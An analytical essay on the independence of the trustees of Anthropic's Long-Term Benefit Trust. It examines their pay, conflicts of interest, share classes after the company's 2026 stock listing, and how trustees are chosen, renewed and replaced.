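# Trustee independence in Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

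## What the Trust is and how it came to its present form

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five outsiders who choose most of the board of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. The trustees do not sit on the board themselves, and Anthropic calls them "financially disinterested", meaning that by design they have no financial stake in the company. Their power comes from a single share of stock, which pays them nothing but lets them elect and remove directors. Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, when the company was private and had a few large investors. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion.

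### How a corporation is governed

In an ordinary American corporation, the stockholders elect a board of directors. The board appoints and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. Stockholders can also remove directors, and can sue them for breach of their fiduciary duties, the legal duties of care and loyalty that come with the seat. Many companies pay directors partly in stock, so a director's wealth rises and falls with the share price. When Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, it described these mechanisms and pointed out that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors. Lawyers disagree about how far directors may favour customers or the public at the stockholders' expense, but stockholders are the only group a director has to please to keep the seat.

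Anthropic objects to this default because of externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction for people who took no part in it, such as the harm from pollution. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company directly, but the general public cannot. So the larger the externalities, the less reason there is to expect a board that answers only to stockholders to serve the public well. Anthropic thinks that AI may produce unprecedented externalities, including national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity as a whole, and that law and social norms have not yet adapted.

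The company wrote that profit and public benefit mostly reinforce each other, and that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It was concerned about extreme events, and gave the example of leaders who put being first to market ahead of checking a new model for catastrophic risks.

### Why a public benefit corporation was not enough

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that Delaware created in 2013. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the company's charter. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is a public document that also fixes the rights of each class of shares. According to CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, Anthropic's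 charter of May 2026 gives the benefit as "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) read copies of the charter that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware and found that the 2021 version instead used the phrase "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

Directors must balance the three interests, but the duty works more like a permission in practice because they decide where the balance lies and outsiders have few ways to contest the result. A public benefit corporation must report on its progress at least once every two years, but the law does not require an independent audit. Stockholders can sue a board that neglects the public benefit if they hold 2% of the stock or stock worth $2 million, as CNA explains. At Anthropic's size, 2% would be worth about $30 billion, so only the $2 million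 threshold is likely to matter. Anthropic has also told investors that its directors are protected from liability when they make informed, disinterested decisions that consider all three interests. Delaware courts have decided very few cases about public benefit corporations, so the strength of the duty is uncertain.

None of this gives the public any power over the board. Directors could legally put safety ahead of revenue, but if they chose not to, only stockholders could replace them. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that this corporate form does not make directors answerable to anyone besides stockholders or change their incentives.

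Under Anthropic's remedy, stockholders would still elect directors, but the company would create what it called "a different kind of stockholder", one with votes for board seats and no interest in the share price. This has the advantage of working within existing corporate law. But a majority of directors would now owe their seats to the trustees, while members of the public would still elect nobody and have no standing to sue. The trustees' independence matters so much because the public benefits only as far as they are willing and able to act on its behalf.

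### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

In a trust, trustees hold property that they must use for the good of someone or something other than themselves. A trust usually has named beneficiaries, who can take a bad trustee to court. A purpose trust, which a Delaware statute allows, has a stated purpose instead of beneficiaries. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, is the fullest public account of how Anthropic used this form. The three were Anthropic's outside counsel in designing and drafting the arrangement, so they are good authorities on what the documents provide, but less obviously good ones on whether the design will work.

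The trust's property is the Class T share. Five voting trustees, usually called just "the trustees", decide how to use it. A Delaware trust institution serves as administrative trustee, with narrow powers meant to keep the Trust under Delaware law and within the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts. The Trust has no beneficiary who could complain if the trustees neglected their task, so the trust agreement, the contract that governs them, has to specify who may enforce it. It gives that right to the company and to certain groups of its stockholders.

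The Trust has the same purpose as Anthropic. Trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances the financial interests of stockholders with the interests of those it affects and with its public benefit. A trustee who ignored stockholders' returns would therefore be neglecting the job, and the purpose is not a mandate to put safety first. Independence can free trustees from private reasons to favor one of these interests over another. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, concluded that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the wording of its purpose seems to support that reading.

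[Correction: the last clause above should read "and the wording of its purpose supports that reading."]

The Class T share carries two rights. The trustees can elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board, and the company must tell them in advance about certain actions that could significantly alter it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives two examples from the charter in force shortly before the listing: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The trustees can't veto a plan they dislike and have to work through the directors they elect. NDTV Profit points out that they can't dismiss the chief executive either. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that Anthropic's filing expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They do advise the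 board and the company's leadership.

### From a committee in 2021 to a listed company in 2026

The idea for the Trust dates from Anthropic's founding in 2021, when its founders left OpenAI to start the company. The investment documents for its Series A funding round that May already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic reworked the legal structure, with outside lawyers looking for weaknesses in it, and considered candidates.

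The Trust got its power when Anthropic closed its Series C, which it announced in May 2023. The company amended its charter to create the Class T stock, and at the same time created a board seat for the Series C and later investors to fill. *Anthropic Report* (2024), a profile by the data vendor Notice, lists 1,000 Class T shares and about 760 million other common shares. Morley and colleagues described the Class T shares' financial claim as very small.

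In September 2023 Anthropic made the Trust public and named the first five trustees, whom its board had chosen. The company called the Trust an experiment and declined to present it as a model for others. The trustees' power would grow in steps until they elected a majority of the board. Large enough majorities of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic's move to the stock market took less than six months. On 1 June 2026 it confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which reviews such documents before a company sells shares to the public. On 17 September a reverse split turned the 1,000 Class T shares into one. Reuters saw a copy of the filing later that month and reported that the seven co-founders would hold a majority of the general votes through a new entity, in a story The Straits Times carried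 as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Anthropic filed the registration statement publicly on 26 October.

On 18 November the regulator declared the registration effective, and Anthropic priced its shares at $83. When trading began the next day, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The offering closed on 20 November. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) puts the gross proceeds at about $93.5 billion, plus roughly $26 billion from a private sale of non-voting shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

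### The five classes of shares

The listing introduced a new share structure. The table uses Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, with details of the holders from Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the co-founders also own about 240 million shares each | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
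| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% on general stockholder matters, including the election of directors other than the Class T directors | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google; also Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
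| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors, a majority of the board | None |

The October filing was a preliminary prospectus and could still change. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the revised November version and gives the same 50.1% to 49.9% split and the same single Class T share. For the exact rights of each class, the final prospectus and the charter filed with it take precedence over both, and over everything Anthropic and its lawyers wrote in earlier years.

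The trustees choose most of the directors, while the founders choose the rest and decide nearly everything else that goes to a stockholder vote. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If no majority emerges, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders. Without such a deadlock, public investors cannot decide the election of any director. The Class F share disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, whereas the Class T share has no expiry date.

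KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that, as a side effect, the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The Trust's value already depended on the trustees' independence, and the exemption makes that independence more important.

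Anyone judging that independence has to ask:

- Does a trustee, or an institution that a trustee runs, stand to gain or lose with Anthropic's fortunes?
- Who decides who becomes a trustee, and who decides whether a trustee stays?
- How many directors can the trustees actually elect and remove, and are those directors enough to carry a vote?
- Who can change or dissolve the Trust against the trustees' wishes?
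- Who can go to court over the Trust's rules, and who is able to read them?
- What have overseers with comparable powers done when a company's leadership wanted something else?
- Which protections could a statute supply that a company cannot credibly write for itself?

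## Whether trustees have a financial interest in Anthropic

Anthropic says that trustees own none of its shares and receive a fixed fee for their work. If so, trustees do not personally gain when the share price rises, which is the main purpose of the arrangement. There is less reason to be confident that trustees have no financial interest through money that reaches their employers or jobs they may take afterwards.

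### How Anthropic words the rule

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it called the members "financially disinterested" and wrote that it had designed the arrangements "to insulate the Trustees from financial interest in Anthropic". The term "financial interest" is broad and could include shares, a consulting contract, or a grant to a trustee's employer. The announcement presented this insulation as an aim and did not list what trustees were forbidden to do.

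The later versions are more concrete. Anthropic (2026) wrote that new trustees "have no financial stake in Anthropic" when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the Trust in January 2026. In July, announcing the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, Anthropic described trustees as independent of management and investors. It also said that they hold no equity, do not share in the profits, and are compensated only for their time and service. The July wording is the easiest to check, but these three tests cover fewer kinds of interest than the 2023 wording did. For example, a trustee whose employer had received a large grant from Anthropic would pass all three.

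Anthropic wrote in its October 2026 registration statement that the Trust "is intended to operate" as a body of financially disinterested trustees. Companies can be liable to investors for false statements in such a filing, which probably explains the cautious wording. Financial Express reported that the filing also bars trustees from buying or holding Anthropic shares, and bars their pay from depending on the company's profits or actions. The final prospectus may word these prohibitions differently.

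None of the three announcements defines "financially disinterested". The natural place for a full definition is the trust agreement, which was still private on 7 October 2026, when loops urged Anthropic to publish it. In the announcements, Anthropic has not said:

- whether a trustee's spouse or children may own Anthropic shares
- whether someone who held shares in the past may become a trustee, and how long before joining they must have sold them
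- whether a trustee may own the company's debt, or shares in its largest investors
- whether any restriction continues after a term ends

The first gap may be the easiest to exploit. If a trustee's spouse could own the stock, the household would have the financial interest that the rule is meant to remove. Many conflict-of-interest rules cover close family for this reason. The trust agreement may do so too, but outsiders cannot assume it does.

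### Shares and pay

The ban on shares presumably also covers stock options, which are rights to buy shares, but it might not cover bonds. Anthropic has bonds outstanding, which thezvi reports are rated one notch below investment grade. A bondholder mainly needs the company to stay solvent and gains little if it grows faster than expected, so a gap for bonds would matter less than one for shares.

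Stock in Anthropic's business partners is a bigger problem, and the reported prohibition mentions only Anthropic's own stock. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic and also sell it computing power. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud contracts and $110 billion on Amazon's, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by thezvi. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon has agreed to cap its stake in Anthropic at 12%. A trustee with a large holding in Amazon would therefore benefit from Anthropic's growth through both Amazon's stake and its computing sales, even without owning Anthropic shares.

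Each trustee receives $400,000 a year in cash, and the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, receives another $25,000. The money ultimately comes from Anthropic, which funds the Trust. The fee is fixed and cannot be tied to the company's actions, so a trustee earns the same whether Anthropic releases a model early, late or not at all.

A fixed fee still gives a trustee a reason to keep the seat. Trustees serve one-year terms, and $400,000 may be a large part of a year's income for a professor or the head of a charity. A trustee who expected to lose the next term over a dispute with management would have a financial reason to avoid the dispute. How serious this concern is depends on who decides whether a trustee stays. If the company has no influence over renewals, the fee gives trustees no reason to defer to it.

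Anthropic paid the Trust $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express. Fees for five trustees at the current rates would come to about $1.5 million over nine months, and the Trust had empty seats for part of that time. So most of the money must have been spent on something else or not spent at all. If it paid for staff and lawyers who answer only to the trustees, it made the trustees more independent, because they would rely less on the company for information and advice. A breakdown of the spending would show whether the money was used this way.

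### Index funds

Now that Anthropic is a listed company, trustees can acquire an interest in it without choosing to, because an index fund buys every company in a list and many pension plans consist largely of such funds. Someone who owns a fund does not directly own its shares, so an ordinary reading of the ban would allow trustees to own index funds that include Anthropic, but a literal reading of "no financial stake" would not.

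A trustee with $2 million in an index fund that is 3% Anthropic would have an indirect stake of $60,000 in the company. If Anthropic's share price fell by 30% and the fund's other holdings kept their value, the trustee would lose $18,000, which is 0.9% of their investment and what a trustee earns in fees in a little over two weeks.

The 30% fall is plausible. Anthropic's shares fell about 20% between their first trade and the next day's close of $88.91, a price given in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The 3% index weight is more speculative. A company worth $1.5 trillion would make up 3% of a $50 trillion index, but index providers commonly count only shares that are free to trade. Anthropic's founders and business partners hold a good deal of its stock, so its weight may well be lower at first.

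A decision to hold back a dangerous model might also hurt the chip makers and cloud companies in the same fund. If companies that depend on AI made up 30% of the fund and fell by 10% on average, the trustee would lose $60,000, more than three times as much as in the first example. But an investor in the whole market also loses money when AI damages other businesses, and so has some reason to care about harms that a person who owned only Anthropic stock could ignore.

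Trustees should not own any Anthropic shares directly. Nobody needs to own them, and a complete ban is easy to check. Disqualifying anyone with an index fund, however, would exclude most people with a pension and remove an incentive too small to matter. A sensible rule for funds would depend on how much a plausible change in Anthropic's share price could alter the trustee's wealth. It might exempt diversified funds with less than 5% in Anthropic, since a 30% fall in the share price would reduce such a fund's value by less than 1.5%, and treat specialist AI or technology funds above that threshold as direct holdings.

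A dollar limit would work less well because a large loss can still be a small share of a trustee's investment. A trustee with $20 million in the fund from the example would lose $180,000, or 0.9% of the investment. Trustees could report any fund above the threshold once a year, along with holdings in Anthropic's main investors and suppliers.

### Employers and charitable money

Trustees have other jobs, and their employers need money. In late October 2026 the trust had four trustees, Shah, Richard Fontaine, Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs, and its fifth seat was vacant (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity, and Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank. Bernanke is a fellow at the Brookings Institution, and Stubbs is an astrophysicist at Harvard.

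Neither Kahn nor Anthropic's notice of Bernanke's appointment mentions any payment from Anthropic or its founders to these four institutions. But neither discusses whether there are such payments, so this is weak evidence that there are none. The obvious places to check are the donor lists that Brookings and the Center for a New American Security publish. It would be better for the Trust itself to state whether there are such payments for every trustee, including gifts from founders and large investors.

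Anthropic has attributed only one trustee's departure to a possible conflict of interest, which involved his employer. Jason Matheny, one of the first five trustees, runs the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises governments. He left the Trust in December 2023 to preempt potential conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to a notice quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He had been publicly named as a trustee about three months earlier.

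Matheny's departure suggests that someone took conflicts of interest seriously, including conflicts that don't involve owning shares. The notice mentioned no financial interest. RAND's advice on AI policy could affect Anthropic, and readers might reasonably have doubted that advice while RAND's chief executive helped oversee the company. But Matheny stepped down before any conflict had come to light, and Anthropic did not say that a rule required him to, so his departure is better evidence of a norm than of an enforced rule.

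Without a published standard, outsiders also can't tell how consistently the Trust applies the norm. Fontaine's think tank works on national security policy, in which AI is now a large subject, and Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another policy institute, when he joined the Trust. The Trust may have had good reasons to treat RAND differently, such as the projects RAND had planned, or it may have become more relaxed.

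Charitable giving creates a larger potential conflict, because so much of it will come from Anthropic stock. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the valuation on listing, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Kahn reports that the fund will give to philanthropic organisations and may also support people harmed by AI, such as workers who lose their jobs to automation.

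Financial Express reports from the October filing that Shah, the chair of the Trust, will be one of the fund's initial managers. He will not own the shares, and the rule as reported does not seem to bar him from the role. But a 30% fall in the share price would cost the fund about $22.5 billion, and a conscientious manager of a charitable fund would care about losing that much, perhaps more than about losing his own money. Shah is also the chief executive of a health charity of the kind that large philanthropic funds often support.

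Shah now has a duty to oversee the company impartially and a role in giving away money whose amount depends on the company's success. These roles can conflict, though none of this suggests that he would act improperly. The simplest remedy would be to give the two jobs to different people. If Shah keeps both, the fund's rules should at least exclude him from any decision about a grant to his own employer.

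The founders' giving raises a similar problem. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to an AI-generated summary that The Straits Times attached to its report on the Founder LLC. The seven founders held about 1.7 billion Class A shares at the end of September 2026, including certain stock options, according to figures Financial Express took from the revised prospectus. At the offer price of $83, those shares are worth about $141 billion, 80% of which is about $113 billion.

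The founders will choose which causes receive this money unless they have already handed that decision to someone else. Donors can sometimes keep the votes on shares they give away. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes the shares of two charities. Employees have also pledged shares, and thezvi notes that their Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged.

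The head of a charity or think tank may hesitate to antagonise people who are about to give away more than $100 billion, so a conflict can arise even if nobody offers a grant or asks for a favour. Two of the first trustees, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action and Zach Robinson, who went on to lead the Centre for Effective Altruism, also ran organisations of this kind. The Trust could reduce the problem by barring gifts from Anthropic, its fund and its founders to a trustee's employer during the trustee's term and for some years afterwards. But good charities would then lose money they could have used well, and some candidates would decline to serve.

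### Jobs at Anthropic after a term

Kahn reports that Cuéllar joined the Trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. In January he was planning to return to Stanford University in July to run a research centre and a scholarship programme. He presumably discussed the job with Anthropic before he left the Trust, but the dates of any talks are not public.

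A senior job at Anthropic can pay far more than a trusteeship. In February 2026 the company gave its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, about 1.86 million restricted stock units, which are promises of shares if certain conditions are met. At the offer price they would be worth about $155 million, or nearly 390 years of a trustee's pay. Cuéllar may receive much less, and Rao had already worked at the company for almost two years. But even a small fraction of Rao's grant would exceed what a trustee could earn by staying.

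A trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its management, and a ban on holding shares during the term doesn't remove that reason. Nothing public suggests that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's decisions as a trustee, but outsiders couldn't tell if it had, because the trustees work in private.

A cooling-off period would deal with much of this. Trustees could agree to take no job or consulting work from Anthropic for two years after leaving, and to report any approach from the company while they serve. Anthropic would occasionally lose a good recruit, but that seems reasonable because the company has many other candidates and the Trust has only five seats. Trustees could still leave for jobs elsewhere, as Paul Christiano did in April 2024 when he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

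Advisory work could also weaken a trustee's independence, though to a lesser degree. Anthropic has said that Bernanke will contribute to its economic research and other areas of its work. Trustees need to understand the company, and helping with its research is one way to do so, but a trustee who has helped shape a project may find it harder to criticise later.

### The directors whom the Trust elects

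The ban on owning shares applies to the trustees but not to the directors they elect. Under a policy that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, non-employee directors receive $100,000 a year in cash, plus annual stock awards worth $325,000 starting with the 2027 annual meeting. According to Financial Express, the policy covers Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whom the Trust elected to the board. He receives another $30,000 in cash for chairing the committee that oversees executive pay.

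A director's standard package comes to $425,000 a year, the same as the chair of the Trust receives, but about three quarters of the director's package is stock and none of the chair's is. A 30% fall in the share price would reduce the value of one year's $325,000 stock award by $97,500. A director who kept four such awards, worth $1.3 million in total when granted, would lose $390,000 if the shares then fell 30% from that value, more than twenty times the loss in the index-fund example.

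These figures cover future awards, but Class T directors may already own shares. Federal rules require a company going public to disclose how many shares each director holds, so the final prospectus should include those numbers. According to loops, the Class T directors in early October were Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, and a fourth seat was vacant. Awards of this size may matter far less to someone as rich as Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, than to a director of ordinary means.

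Anthropic set up the Trust to counterbalance the usual incentives, including stock pay. With the new policy, the people who vote on whether to delay a product have a personal stake in the share price, while the trustees have no such stake but do not vote.

A board that must balance stockholders' interests against the public's can reasonably include people who share in the stockholders' gains, as long as someone without a stake has the power to replace them. But the trustees' financial independence does not make the board financially independent. If the trustees want directors with no stake, they could look for candidates willing to decline the stock, or press the board to offer cash instead.

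### Whether people with no stake make good monitors

The founders' large financial interest in Anthropic is a reason for trustees to have none. Each founder holds around 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. If holding back a model caused the share price to fall 30%, each would lose about $6 billion on paper. They might still make the right decision, and because of their pledges, charities would bear most of the loss. But it is safer to involve some people who would lose nothing, especially when the company is racing to release a model first.

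But people with no financial stake in a company may not try very hard to oversee it. An investor with a billion dollars in a company has good reason to read its reports closely and to object when something looks wrong. A trustee on a fixed fee earns the same whether the work is careful or careless. Most of the current trustees also have demanding jobs elsewhere, and no beneficiary can enforce their duties. Companies give stock to directors partly to avoid this problem.

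Anthropic's 2023 announcement contains two partial, indirect replies to the objection. The company had spent a year searching for people of "thoughtfulness, strong character, and a deep understanding" of AI's effects, so it was relying on motives other than money. It also wanted the trustees to concentrate on long-range dangers, and investors had plenty of reason to watch the company's commercial performance.

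The second reply is better. Giving trustees stock would make them more attentive to the share price, which investors and founders already watch closely, but not to harms that fall on people outside the company, and those harms are the reason for having trustees. The original worry remains, though, because a fixed fee doesn't reward attention to those harms either. The Trust has to rely on the trustees' conscience and reputation, and reputation is a weak incentive when outsiders cannot see what the trustees do.

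There is a little evidence that the trustees work slowly. Jay Kreps, a director elected by the Trust, resigned in May 2026, which loops presumes was because of a conflict of interest, and the trustees had not filled his seat by early October. A careful search can take months, and the original search for trustees took a year. Still, an investor preparing for one of the largest stock market listings in history would probably have been more impatient to fill the seat. Publishing how often the trustees meet and how much time they spend on the work would be an easy way to address this doubt.

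Having no financial stake also doesn't protect overseers from pressure by people who have one. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits when they dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. They reversed the decision five days later under pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable equity, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Anthropic's employees and investors now own stock worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so trustees who acted against the share price would face similar pressure from them.

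## How trustees are chosen, renewed and replaced

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023, and since then the sitting trustees have elected new ones after consulting the company. Trustees serve one-year terms, and stockholders have no vote in choosing them. The Trust has had at least one empty seat since December 2023, so two votes may often have been enough to elect a new trustee.

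### The procedure

In 2023 Anthropic said that its board had chosen the first trustees after a year of search and interviews. According to a press report quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the company's executives picked them for their expertise in three fields. The accounts are compatible because Dario and Daniela Amodei were executives as well as directors. The people who made the first appointments therefore included the people whom the trustees would oversee.

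Later appointments work differently:

1. A seat becomes free because a trustee resigns or reaches the end of a one-year term.
2. The remaining trustees look for a candidate and ask the company's directors and chief executive for their views.
3. The trustees vote.
4. The new trustee serves for a year, after which the trustees can renew the term or let it end.

Anthropic's notices of new appointments describe the second step only as "in consultation with Anthropic". Morley and colleagues, who helped draft the rules, write more precisely that trustees must "consult with and consider the views of" the directors and the chief executive. On an ordinary reading, the trustees must ask for an opinion and think about it, but the decision is theirs. They would break the rule if they appointed someone without telling the company, but not if they listened to the chief executive's objections and appointed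 the person anyway.

Anthropic probably cannot block a candidate for trustee. Neither the company nor its lawyers mention a veto, and the lawyers had little reason to omit one from an account that describes several other protections for the company and its stockholders. However, the private trust agreement might contain further rules about selection, as loops points out. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (22 October 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the provisions governing the Trust were still undisclosed.

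Management can influence the choice of a trustee without a veto. When Richard Fontaine joined in June 2025, he mentioned his conversations with "Dario, Daniela, and the LTBT team" in the statement that Anthropic published. A candidate who felt unwelcome after such conversations might withdraw. The trustees also need to work with the company's leaders, so they may be reluctant to elect someone those leaders oppose. Dario or Daniela Amodei has publicly praised each of the four trustees elected so far. This praise doesn't show who proposed them, and companies normally praise new trustees when announcing them. Still, there is no public case of the trustees electing someone whom management opposed. Such a case would be the best evidence that the trustees remain free to choose after consulting management.

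Press reports sometimes describe Anthropic as appointing the trustees itself. Kahn writes that Anthropic named Christopher Stubbs to the Trust, and Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reported in July 2026 that the company planned to appoint a fifth trustee. This wording is probably shorthand, since Anthropic credits the Trust with the appointments in its own notices.

The listing does not seem to have changed the procedure. Anthropic described the trustees on the cover of its October registration statement much as it had in 2023, and Financial Express reported that the November revision still listed five independent trustees. Neither source describes a new way of choosing them, though the final prospectus may.

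### Renewal and removal

Morley and colleagues explain that terms last one year so that trustees are "frequently reevaluated by their peers". They present the short terms and the duty to consult as accountability that balances the trustees' independence. That description is fair, and it implies that both rules make the trustees somewhat less independent than they would otherwise be.

The trustees' fees give them a reason to want another term, so it matters who decides on renewals. Formally, the other trustees decide. But if a renewal counts as an appointment, they must also consult the chief executive about each colleague every year. He could then privately raise doubts about a difficult trustee without having to prove misconduct, though he would still have to persuade the other trustees. If the duty to consult covers only new trustees, he would not have this opportunity. Anthropic could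 settle which reading is correct by publishing one clause of the trust agreement.

Outsiders cannot easily tell a resignation from a decision not to renew. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson had "concluded their terms". Both had joined when the Trust was founded, so their colleagues must have renewed them at least twice. Both spoke warmly of Anthropic's leadership on leaving, and nothing suggests a dispute. But Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether they had wanted to stay, and a trustee whose colleagues had pushed them out might have spoken just as warmly.

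Anthropic does not explain in its public descriptions of the Trust who can remove a trustee mid-term. The other trustees may be able to do so by vote. Delaware law also allows a court to remove a trustee for breach of trust or unfitness, though normally someone entitled to bring the case must ask it to. A merely passive trustee would probably be safe from a lawsuit. The lack of a published removal rule is less serious than it would be for a body with long terms, because every term ends within a year and the trustees can usually wait for a colleague's term to run out.

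Anthropic can also vacate a seat informally by hiring the trustee. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move to the company in August 2026 reduced the Trust from four members to three. Nothing suggests that Anthropic hired him to remove him from the Trust, and he was an obvious candidate for a job in global affairs. But the company could try to remove a critical trustee with a generous job offer, and the other trustees would have no say in whether their colleague accepted it.

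### Trustees and vacancies since 2023

Nine people had served as trustees by late October 2026.

| Trustee | Joined | Left | Main occupation while a trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | 2023 | Still serving | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 | January 2026 | Chief executive, Evidence Action |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | December 2023 | Chief executive, RAND Corporation |
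| Paul Christiano | 2023 | April 2024 | Founder, Alignment Research Center |
| Zach Robinson | 2023 | January 2026 | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US; later chief executive, Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 | Still serving | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026 | August 2026 | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, until his planned return to Stanford in July |
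| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 | Still serving | Distinguished fellow, Brookings Institution |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 | Still serving | Professor of physics and of astronomy, Harvard University |

All five of the Trust's seats were filled until December 2023, when Matheny left because of possible conflicts with RAND's work. The Trust had at least one vacancy throughout the following 34 months. The next table shows how many votes would have made a simple majority of the trustees in office. The actual voting rule is in the trust agreement and may be stricter.

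| Period | Trustees in office | Votes for a simple majority | Elected at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2023 | 5 | 3 | Nobody |
| December 2023 to April 2024 | 4 | 3 | Nobody |
| April 2024 to June 2025 | 3 | 2 | Fontaine |
| June 2025 to January 2026 | 4 | 3 | Cuéllar |
| January to July 2026 | 3 | 2 | Bernanke |
| July to August 2026 | 4 | 3 | Nobody |
| August to October 2026 | 3 | 2 | Stubbs |
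| From 21 October 2026 | 4 | 3 | Fifth seat still vacant in late October |

Under a simple majority, two votes were enough to elect Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs. Cuéllar's election is harder to reconstruct because Anthropic announced it together with the departures of Bahl and Robinson. If both of them voted, he needed three votes out of four. If they had already stepped back, Shah and Fontaine alone chose him.

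The trust agreement might instead require a majority of all five seats. A candidate would then always need three votes, so whenever the Trust had only three members, any one of them could have kept a seat empty. Without that requirement, two trustees could fill a seat on their own. A Trust with five members would avoid both problems.

Vacancies can also magnify a small majority. Suppose two of three trustees share a view and the third does not. If a simple majority can appoint trustees, the two can fill both empty seats with people who agree with them, giving their view four of the five votes. This is not evidence that anyone has used the vacancies this way, and the trustees may simply have been careful. But the board's year-long search filled five seats, while the first replacement for Matheny or Christiano took until June 2025, a year and a half after Matheny left. Anthropic has not announced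 a deadline for filling a seat.

### What self-election protects against

Trustees elect trustees, so an investor who bought every Class A share would still have no vote on who becomes one. Unlike directors of an ordinary company, trustees therefore need not fear that stockholders will replace them after a decision that hurts the share price. Unless somebody changes the Trust's rules, a hostile investor who wanted control of the Trust would have to persuade the trustees themselves.

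Morley and colleagues compare the way the Trust chooses its trustees to the way many hospitals and other commercial nonprofits choose their directors. This familiar arrangement has kept many institutions stable for a long time. The comparison is less reassuring on oversight. A state attorney general can usually intervene when the board of an American charity fails badly, but Morley and colleagues mention no public official with such a power over the Trust.

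Self-election also preserves the influence of Anthropic's board, which chose the first trustees. The board had picked all three trustees who elected Fontaine, and he then helped choose later members. By late October 2026 Shah was the only one of the original five still serving, but he chairs the Trust and is the only person who was a trustee for all four elections. People tend to choose colleagues whose judgement resembles their own, so the first group's outlook can last long after its members have left. That would be good if the board chose wisely in 2023, but if it mostly chose people who were comfortable with the founders, later trustees would have no particular reason to correct the mistake.

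Short terms let a majority entrench itself much faster. If a full Trust split three to two, the three could decline to renew the other two and replace them within twelve months. A trustee who expects to be in a minority therefore has a reason to keep quiet, even if the company has no part in renewals. Before becoming a trustee, Bernanke worked under nearly the opposite system at the Federal Reserve, where governors serve terms of up to 14 years, largely so that nobody can threaten them with early replacement.

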